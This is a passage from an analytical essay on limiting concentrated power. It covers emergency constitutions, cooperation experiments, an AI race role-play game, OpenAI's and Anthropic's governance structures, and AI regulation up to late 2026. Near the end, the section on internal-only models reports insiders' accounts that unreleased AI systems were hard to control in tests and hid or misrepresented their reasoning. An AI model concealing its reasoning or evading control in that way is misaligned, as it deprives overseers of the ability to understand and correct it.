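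The pandemic reversed one of the earlier findings. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was better. This may be partly because strict rules are easier to break and independent courts are more willing to say when a government has broken them. In July 2021, for example, Spain's constitutional court ruled by six votes to five that the government had used the wrong kind of emergency to impose its first lockdown. A count of unlawful acts can therefore make a country with effective limits look worse than one whose ruler has no legal limits.

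It is unclear how strict emergency rules should be. In *Emergencies* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt find that human rights suffer more after natural disasters in countries where an emergency is easy to declare, and that more people die in equally severe disasters where the constitution gives the executive greater advantages. They suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. But in the study of 853 declarations, unlawful emergencies were more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration, perhaps because governments in a hurry skipped the vote. During the pandemic, permissive emergency provisions also went with more unlawful behaviour, which does not fit well with a simple trade-off where loose rules permit more harm and strict ones provoke more breaches.

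## Laboratory experiments and role-playing exercises

Laboratory experiments can avoid the selection problem, because researchers can assign a rule at random, or compare groups that chose the rule with groups that had it imposed on them. But the players are usually students with a few dollars at stake, and none of them can use force to override the rule.

### Moving to a group that can punish

Many of these experiments use a public goods game, in which each player gains by leaving others to pay for something that benefits everyone. The economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published a well-known version in 2006. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues later repeated it in seven European laboratories and reported the results in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*.

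Each player gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6 and split it equally among the players. In a group of twelve, each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. But each token in the fund returns only 1.6/12, or 0.13, to the player who contributed it. If eleven players contribute everything and the twelfth keeps everything, the eleven get 29.3 each and the twelfth gets 49.3.

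At the start of every round, each of the twelve players chooses one of two groups. Both groups play the game, and then every player receives another 20 tokens. In one group, members can spend these to reward or punish each other, and each token spent on punishment removes three of the target's tokens. If all twelve players are in that group, a player gains 17.3 tokens by keeping everything, and the others can cancel this gain by spending six tokens in total.

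Only 37 per cent of the 84 players in the original experiment began in the group with punishment, and they earned less than the others in the first round. By the thirtieth and last round, 93 per cent had chosen it. Its members contributed an average of 19.3 tokens and earned 51.4, compared with 3.2 and 41.9 in the other group. Lo Iacono and colleagues found much the same with 1,008 players in seven laboratories, five of which met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford only 64 per cent of players ended up in the group with punishment, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than the other group in the last round.

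These players came to prefer an institution that limited them, but it took time. In most laboratories, the group with punishment earned less for about the first five rounds, and in Valencia for about the first ten. A new institution may not have that long to show results during a rapid transition. The players also had an easier task than real founders, because the experimenters had already built the institution and anyone could join or leave it for free.

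### Agreeing to be bound

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009), players decided for themselves whether to set up an institution. Groups of four played 20 rounds, and each player received 20 points per round. In one version, every point contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 points. Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to join an organisation that made its members contribute all their points. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and the organisation formed only if all the willing players agreed to it. Its members shared a cost of 2 points. Outsiders benefited from the members' contributions but could keep their own points.

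Each member of an organisation of three earns 0.4 × 60 − 2/3, or 23.3 points, more than the 20 each would have if nobody contributed. The outsider keeps 20 points and receives 24, for a total of 44. If all four join, each gets 31.5. Purely selfish players should therefore be willing to form an organisation of three, though each would prefer to be the one left out.

The players instead formed an organisation in 43 per cent of rounds, and 83 per cent of those organisations included all four players. When only three were willing to join, they usually refused to go ahead, although each would have earned 3.3 points more by doing so. Kosfeld and colleagues explain this as a dislike of unfairness. In their model, each point of the outsider's lead lowers a member's satisfaction by the equivalent of *α*/3 points. The outsider leads by 20.7 points, so anyone whose *α* is above about 0.48 would prefer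 to have no organisation.

Refusing can also bring the outsider in. If the other three will not proceed alone, the outsider is likely to earn 20 by staying out instead of 44, so joining for 31.5 becomes the better choice. Organisations of all four did become more common in later rounds. But this pressure works only on an outsider who needs the others. A country that expected to do well on its own would lose little if the organisation collapsed, and the others would mostly hurt themselves by refusing. The experiment also tested only whether people would join, because the software then made members contribute.

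### Rules chosen by vote

People may obey a rule more readily when they have chosen it. Testing this brings back the selection problem, since the groups decide how to vote. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports an experiment with 276 Brown University undergraduates that avoided this problem.

The students played in pairs drawn from groups of four. If both cooperated, each got 50 points, and if neither did, each got 40. If only one cooperated, the defector got 60 and the partner got 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would cut the lone defector's 60 to 48. The computer then decided at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it decided at random whether to impose the fine. The researchers could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group or the computer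 had chosen it.

Among students who had voted for the fine, 82 per cent cooperated in the next round if the vote had introduced it, compared with 58 per cent if the computer had. Students who had voted against it cooperated about 41 or 42 per cent of the time in both cases.

The fine was only just large enough to matter. If a student's partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is better than defecting when

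50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 94 per cent. The students thus had to be very confident in each other, and a vote may have helped by making cooperation the obvious thing to expect. A follow-up fits this explanation. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, in *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the effect in the original data but found none in a work task where a person's pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

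The vote was less encouraging, because about 47 per cent of the students voted against the fine even though mutual cooperation was not stable without it.

Voting can also protect people who have no vote. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave groups of five a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. Later groups could not reward or punish earlier ones, so a selfish player had no reason to take less.

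When players decided separately, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10, but one or two greedy players were often enough to exhaust a pool. Of the 18 pools due to pass to a second group, only 4 survived the first. In another 20 games, the players voted and everyone took the median amount, and all 20 pools survived throughout. Three moderate players could now outvote two greedy ones, and the share of moderate players rose to 88 per cent, perhaps because nobody had to fear being the only one to hold back. *Cooperating with the future*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records a successful replication from 2018. Punishment worked less well than voting. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let group members punish each other in a similar game and found it only partly successful.

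The vote worked because most players already wanted to leave something behind. A greedy majority would have used the same vote to empty the pool. Restraint also became harder to sustain when players had to give up more. Each time the researchers lowered the safe limit by 10 units, the chance that a pool survived fell by about 15 percentage points.

### When some players are stronger

Hauser and colleagues also tried a vote that bound only three of the five players. If those three take 10 units each, the other two can take only 20 between them before the pool collapses, so one greedy unbound player can ruin it. In simulations that drew at random from the players' real decisions, 84 per cent of pools survived fifteen successive groups when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound only three players. The two unbound players had no extra money or force, but their exemption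 gave them de facto power over the pool.

Real parties also differ in how much they can hurt each other. Nikos Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace studied the effect of this inequality in a public goods experiment, published in 2010, in which some players' punishments did more damage than others'. Groups with unequal punishing power cooperated about as well as equal groups with the same average power. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones but punished more and earned more.

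This was a mild form of inequality, because the weak could still hurt the strong. Suppose instead that in Gürerk's game, each punishment token took only half a token from one well-protected player. The other eleven would have to spend 35 tokens, or about 3.2 each, to cancel that player's gain of 17.3. The player's full contribution is worth only 2.7 to each of them, so they would lose more from a round of punishment than they would gain from a round of cooperation. Punishment would be worthwhile only if it secured cooperation for several rounds.

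The experiment closest to the pessimist's claim is Cason and Mui's 2007 study of joint resistance, which used a one-shot version of Weingast's game with a leader and two weaker players. Without communication, leaders left both weaker players alone 7 per cent of the time. When the two could send each other non-binding messages about whether they would resist, this rose to between 25 and 37 per cent, depending on when they sent them. Talk helped more than theory predicts, since selfish players should have ignored such messages. But most leaders still took advantage of someone, and leaders who could read the messages used them to choose a victim.

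### Playing governments and AI companies

Role-playing exercises are less controlled than laboratory experiments but more realistic. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years, in which a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its AI research effort. Teams can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice.

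Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. The players came from universities, think tanks, AI companies, insurers and student groups, mainly in Europe and North America. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

The companies usually raced each other. They told governments that safety mattered while often neglecting it themselves. Governments tended to respond to problems that earlier AI systems had caused. Theft of AI secrets was very common. In quite a few sessions, the trailing side attacked the leading side to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI. In about a third of the more recent sessions, China seized Taiwan's chip factories.

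The losing side's attacks are consistent with the commitment problem. The facilitators think players felt justified in attacking because no treaty protected their country's independence from a rival with far more powerful AI. They came to regard such a treaty as critical to a good outcome, which supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for agreeing on one early.

Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few sessions, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact count. When teams signed such an agreement, the facilitator could privately ask each one whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every session. Some teams did pause development earlier, and this often prevented a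 catastrophe.

The strongest party was not always a government. The Chinese government and its company often acted as one team. In the United States, when the government partnered with AI companies late, the companies often decided whether to deploy the final system, while the government supplied military protection. But players tended to reject the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future.

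Some of these results follow from the game's design. The designers let companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so governments' slowness is partly an assumption. They also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, although progress since then has been closer to the game than to their forecasts. Early versions included other teams, but the designers found that teams without advanced AI rarely affected the outcome. With so few teams, the game has little room for the joint resistance in Weingast's model.

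The records are also thin, as facilitators filled in a standard report for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The three people who interpreted the results had designed and run the game. The analysis leaves out sessions that used a "policy tree", a set of AI governance policies that the designers added to the game in 2023. The published results therefore provide little evidence about how the game goes when players have worked-out policies to choose from.

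The sessions are better evidence of what informed people expect rivals to do than of what governments would do. Those expectations still matter, because a government that expects everyone to cheat has little reason to sign an agreement. Expectations from exercises can also shape forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, its widely read scenario of April 2025. A scenario that agrees with the exercises behind it does not independently confirm them.

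Role-playing exercises could test preemption more directly if organisers randomly assigned similar groups, as in a laboratory experiment, to two versions of the same scenario, one of which starts with an inspection agency already operating. They could then compare how often the leading team breaks its promises in each version.

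## AI companies' limits on themselves

No team in Intelligence Rising held back its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, but real companies occasionally have. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That same month its rival Anthropic, also judging its own models, said that the most capable ones needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

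The founders of both companies had worried about unchecked power and set up bodies to limit themselves early on, which makes the companies a fairly direct test of preemption. A useful question about each body is whether the company can remove the overseer or rewrite the rule by itself. A limit that the company can lift alone may still prevent careless mistakes, but it lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it.

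### OpenAI's nonprofit board

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. By 2017 they were discussing a new structure that could raise far more money for computers, and Musk wanted control of it. Hall (2026), in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, quotes an email in which Brockman and Sutskever objected to a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They reminded Musk that he feared the same thing from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind. So the founders recognised the danger of concentrated power years before they had a powerful product, when the structure was still easy to change.

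Musk left the board in 2018. The next year OpenAI created a for-profit company to attract investors, but kept it under the nonprofit's board, which could dismiss the chief executive. Most directors had no financial stake in the business, and their duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. The board also chose its own members, so neither the investors nor the chief executive had a legal way to remove it.

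The board used its power on Friday 17 November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board refused on Sunday night and appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. On Tuesday night the two sides agreed that Altman would come back, and only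 one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the staff and Microsoft had more power in practice. Most of the company's value lay in people who could leave, and Microsoft could give them salaries and computers. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk.

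In Weingast's game, joint resistance protects a limit on the ruler, but here the employees' joint resistance defeated one. An employee who resigned alone would have given up a great deal and achieved little. Employees could see from the letter how many others were willing to leave, much as public announcements helped American cities adopt railway time together.

The board also made it hard for anyone to take its side, because it never described a specific breach that outsiders could judge. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that an independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Employees might have reacted differently if the directors had blocked a particular model and published their reasons. The episode is therefore better evidence about whether a board can remove a popular chief executive than about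 whether it can stop a dangerous release. The directors did win some concessions. Altman accepted an investigation and returned without a board seat, though he regained the seat in March 2024.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

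Under the final arrangement of October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of it. A memorandum with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. It also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits.

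OpenAI cannot change these terms alone, because it agreed them with the state, and the business cannot dismiss the foundation's directors. But many of those directors also sit on the board of the business, so they are often overseeing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but worries about "the potential for profits". Even a director who serves only the foundation has some reason to want the business to grow, since the foundation's stake gains $26 billion for every $100 billion increase in the business's value.

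OpenAI has kept a few overseers off the board of its business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has no seat on it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the business board's meetings without a vote.

OpenAI's ordinary procedure for releases is much weaker. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. OpenAI can rewrite the framework when it likes. A revision in April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

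Musk also tried to stop the restructuring in court. He sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he gave it money. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the change while the case continued, and OpenAI completed it before trial. Musk by then owned a competing AI company, so his motives were open to question. The attorneys general had more leverage because OpenAI wanted their agreement before it went ahead.

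### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Several people who left OpenAI in 2020 founded Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that makes the Claude models. In 2023 it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a special class of stock lets the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors, and that this power grew as the company passed certain dates and funding targets.

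By 2026 the trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors. One of its four left in May, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust therefore went months without the majority it was still entitled to appoint.

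Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The prospectus it filed with American regulators, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), divides the company's stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
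| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Other employees | A few specified matters | No |

The founders' share keeps 50.1 per cent of the vote however much stock the company issues. If all the other shares together carried a billion votes, the founders' single share would carry about 1.004 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote. If they cannot reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of the public shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The arrangement largely avoids what Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk about in 2017, since no single person controls the company, but it still leaves a small group with great power.

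The trust's majority is also less secure than the table suggests. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three directors directly and the shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control this committee, and one of them, company president Daniela Amodei, sits on it. Stock exchange rules would normally require a committee of independent directors, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board. The exemption the trust's majority creates therefore helps the founders limit the trust's power.

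To outvote the founders' directors, the trust therefore needs a seventh director whom the founders were willing to accept. Once in office, that director may be the most independent person on the board, because the trust and the founders' committee would both have to agree to remove them.

It is less clear who can change the trust itself. Before the share sale, the company's charter gave shareholders no way to overrule it, and loops notes that converting its special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent. But Anthropic had said in 2023 that a supermajority of stockholders, whose size it did not specify, could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, Anthropic's managers would need employees' support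 to remove their overseer. They could plausibly get it, since most of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board in November 2023.

Mowshowitz also expects the trust to take full control only after enough founders have left, which may be long after the period of rapid AI progress it was meant to help govern. He regards the trust as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that its newest trustee is a physicist.

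The trust does not manage the company or set its strategy. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, though a majority of directors could. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

### Constitutions for models

In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised "constitution" for Claude, a long document about the values and conduct it wants to train into the model. Andy Hall, a political economist who has helped design oversight for Meta, replied in *The Enlightened Absolutists* that the document is thoughtful but does not constrain the company, which writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it whenever it wants. Hall calls this "enlightened absolutism" and compares it to the rule of Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance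 but left no institution that could hold his successors to it. Hall thinks OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is also only guidance, though he gives OpenAI credit for not calling it a constitution.

One reply is that a document used to train a model can still limit the people who control the model. Claude's constitution directs it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. In Dragu and Polborn's account, officials can stop an abuse by jointly refusing to carry it out. If AI takes over their work, a model that refuses could preserve some of that protection. Its refusal would work best against a customer or a rogue executive who could use the model but not retrain it. It is a weak limit on the company as a whole, because Anthropic could train a more obedient version and outsiders might never know.

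Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven people whose only task would be to prevent an AI dictatorship by a company, a government or an AI system. A contract would give them access to safety evaluations, internal deliberations and decisions about releases. They could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review, by their own vote or after a petition from employees. If Anthropic would not accept the power to delay releases, the board could at least warn the public.

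This would pass the test only if Anthropic could not dismiss the members or end the contract on its own, and Hall insists on both conditions. Someone would also need the right to sue, and the penalty would have to exceed what the company gained by ignoring the board. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months. A delay that halved that growth would have cost it about $2.6 billion in revenue that quarter. If the penalty were much smaller than that, the company could pay it and still gain from breaking the rule.

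Hall expects the objection that a company which accepts delays will lose to rivals that don't. He suggests that Anthropic promise to accept an outside board with the power to halt releases if OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same. Insisting that everyone join may bring in the last party, as in Kosfeld's experiment, but probably not a company that expects to win the race without the others. Anthropic seems to share the worry about acting alone. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as accepting outside evaluators inside the company now, but postponing most other limits on the pace of development until the whole industry adopts them.

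Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, objects that when a company sets up a body to supervise it, the company also controls which questions that body can examine and how long its authority lasts. This objection applies to Hall's board too. Hall cites Meta's Oversight Board as a precedent for enforcement by contract, but Meta changed its rules in January 2025 without consulting that board. Stanger would rather have libraries and other civic bodies found and govern their own AI systems. That would give people an alternative to the large companies, but it would not stop one of those companies from releasing a dangerous model. Hall's board is more useful for that purpose, provided that the company cannot later narrow the board's remit.

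### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described systems far more powerful than the public ones. Some of these systems had been difficult or impossible to control in tests, and had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations of it. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first.

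The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how representative they are, but some of the concern was already public. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September said more senior employees were more worried, according to Fortune (2026). Neither company disputed the account in its reply. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Each company can reverse these statements of intent.

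Representative Greg Casar responded to the employees' warning by saying that Americans deserved to hear from them directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. The leak did part of what Hall wanted his board to do by alerting people who could act together. But the anonymous employees could only describe the evidence, which an official board could have published.

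The companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from some misuse, but it would leave control of the most capable systems with a few executives and their staff. Anthropic has already done this on a small scale. In August it described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data and which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If an intelligence explosion happens, it will probably begin with models used in this way, because AI companies do their research internally.

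A 90-day delay on releases does not affect a model that the company never intends to release. OpenAI's safety committee can require changes to safety procedures as well as halt releases, so it may have more room to act. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Before the share sale, Anthropic's charter required it to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gave the trust's directors a chance to object. The rule did not apply to models used only inside the company.

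## Government and international rules for AI since 2023

Since 2023 the European Union and a few American states have passed binding laws on advanced AI, which companies cannot change at will as they can their own safety policies. The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises.

| Regime | Who made it | What it binds | Who enforces it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
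| EU AI Act (2024) | The Commission, the Parliament and the member states | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities | The same three bodies, acting together |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | The state legislature and governor | Developers of the largest models | The state attorney general | The legislature, though Congress could override it |
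| White House Accord (2026) | The president and six companies | Nobody, legally | Nobody | The signatories |

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal classified AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. This approach suits general-purpose models badly because a developer cannot know all the ways people will use one. During the negotiations, the European Parliament pressed for separate duties for the developers of these models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups. The final Act kept the binding duties and became law in 2024.

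Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce serious dangers. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the rules for these developers have applied since August 2025, and that the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is generally 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also demand that a developer withdraw a model from the European market, a serious threat because no other regulator can give the company access to those customers.

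The EU's rules for high-risk AI were the first to be postponed. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said technical standards and guidelines had to be ready first. The article also mentions lobbying by large American and European technology firms. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start in December 2027, and those for products such as medical devices in August 2028.

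A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. This delay therefore gives companies sixteen more months to launch recruitment or credit-scoring systems that may never have to comply.

The same amendment made other parts of the Act stricter. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the AI Office can now carry out inspections and charge companies up to 5 per cent of their average daily turnover while a breach continues. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She concludes that the EU has only gained time.

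The postponed rules in the EU AI Act fall largely on employers, banks, hospitals and their suppliers, while the duties on the biggest AI developers remain. This is encouraging, because a pessimist would expect the strongest companies to win relief first, but the Commission has had the power to fine those developers for only four months. The Act also exempts military uses, and it mainly covers models on the European market, so it applies less to models that stay inside a company.

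### American states and Washington

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

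California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity is probably the stronger penalty. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after its governor insisted on bringing the bill closer to California's.

Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws without first passing a national one. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The White House and several large technology companies supported the provision, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July, after governors and child-safety campaigners objected. The vote is good evidence that the richest companies can lose even when the president supports them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney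 general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The order cannot itself override a state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI of any kind. The companies promised to monitor their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promised to bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing problems.

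Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty or penalty and gives no federal agency the job of supervising the companies, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord sets no common testing method and has no government-appointed auditor, so each company can choose who examines it. The president had briefly seemed to prefer more government involvement. In June he ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary. In October he also announced a federal task force, due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in about February 2027.

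Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on some dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report.

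Public deadlines make a broken promise as easy to notice as a breach of the seabed rules, but a company that misses one faces only the penalties that customers, investors or politicians choose to impose. The most credible threat is legislation, and the Accord includes an acknowledgement that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

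### Two bills in Congress

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

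Requiring officials to prove that a disaster is imminent before they can act to prevent it would bring back Collingridge's dilemma. The company drafted rules for its own industry, which is consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation. Publicity made it retreat on one of those rules within days, which the theory may explain less well.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the opposite approach in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI that exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Critics object that the list of traits is too broad, and Reason, a libertarian magazine, ran an article headlined *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November Casar said that a narrower ban,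 on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. That ban would directly target an intelligence explosion. It would also need to define clearly what it prohibits, since AI companies already use their models for a growing share of their research, and that work has no measure as simple as an embryo's age in days.

### Who shapes the rules

In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice. He cites *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2024), a study by Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith that used responses to public consultations on the EU's rules. Organisations of every kind wanted some regulation, but businesses worried less about AI and preferred laxer rules than other groups. The difference was larger in countries with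 strong AI industries.

Those responses show what companies want, but not whether they get it. To study how companies influence policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These are informed impressions, and they cannot show how often industry pressure changed a rule.

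The European delay shows how hard it is to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, which requires more than lobbying followed by a delay. Companies lobbied for looser rules and got more time, but the technical standards were late anyway. German IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the original deadline practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

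The industry is also divided. A political fund called Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. As with Stigler's farmers and railways, this division makes it harder for one interest to control the outcome, although people without an AI company's money have less say.

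### The law that already exists

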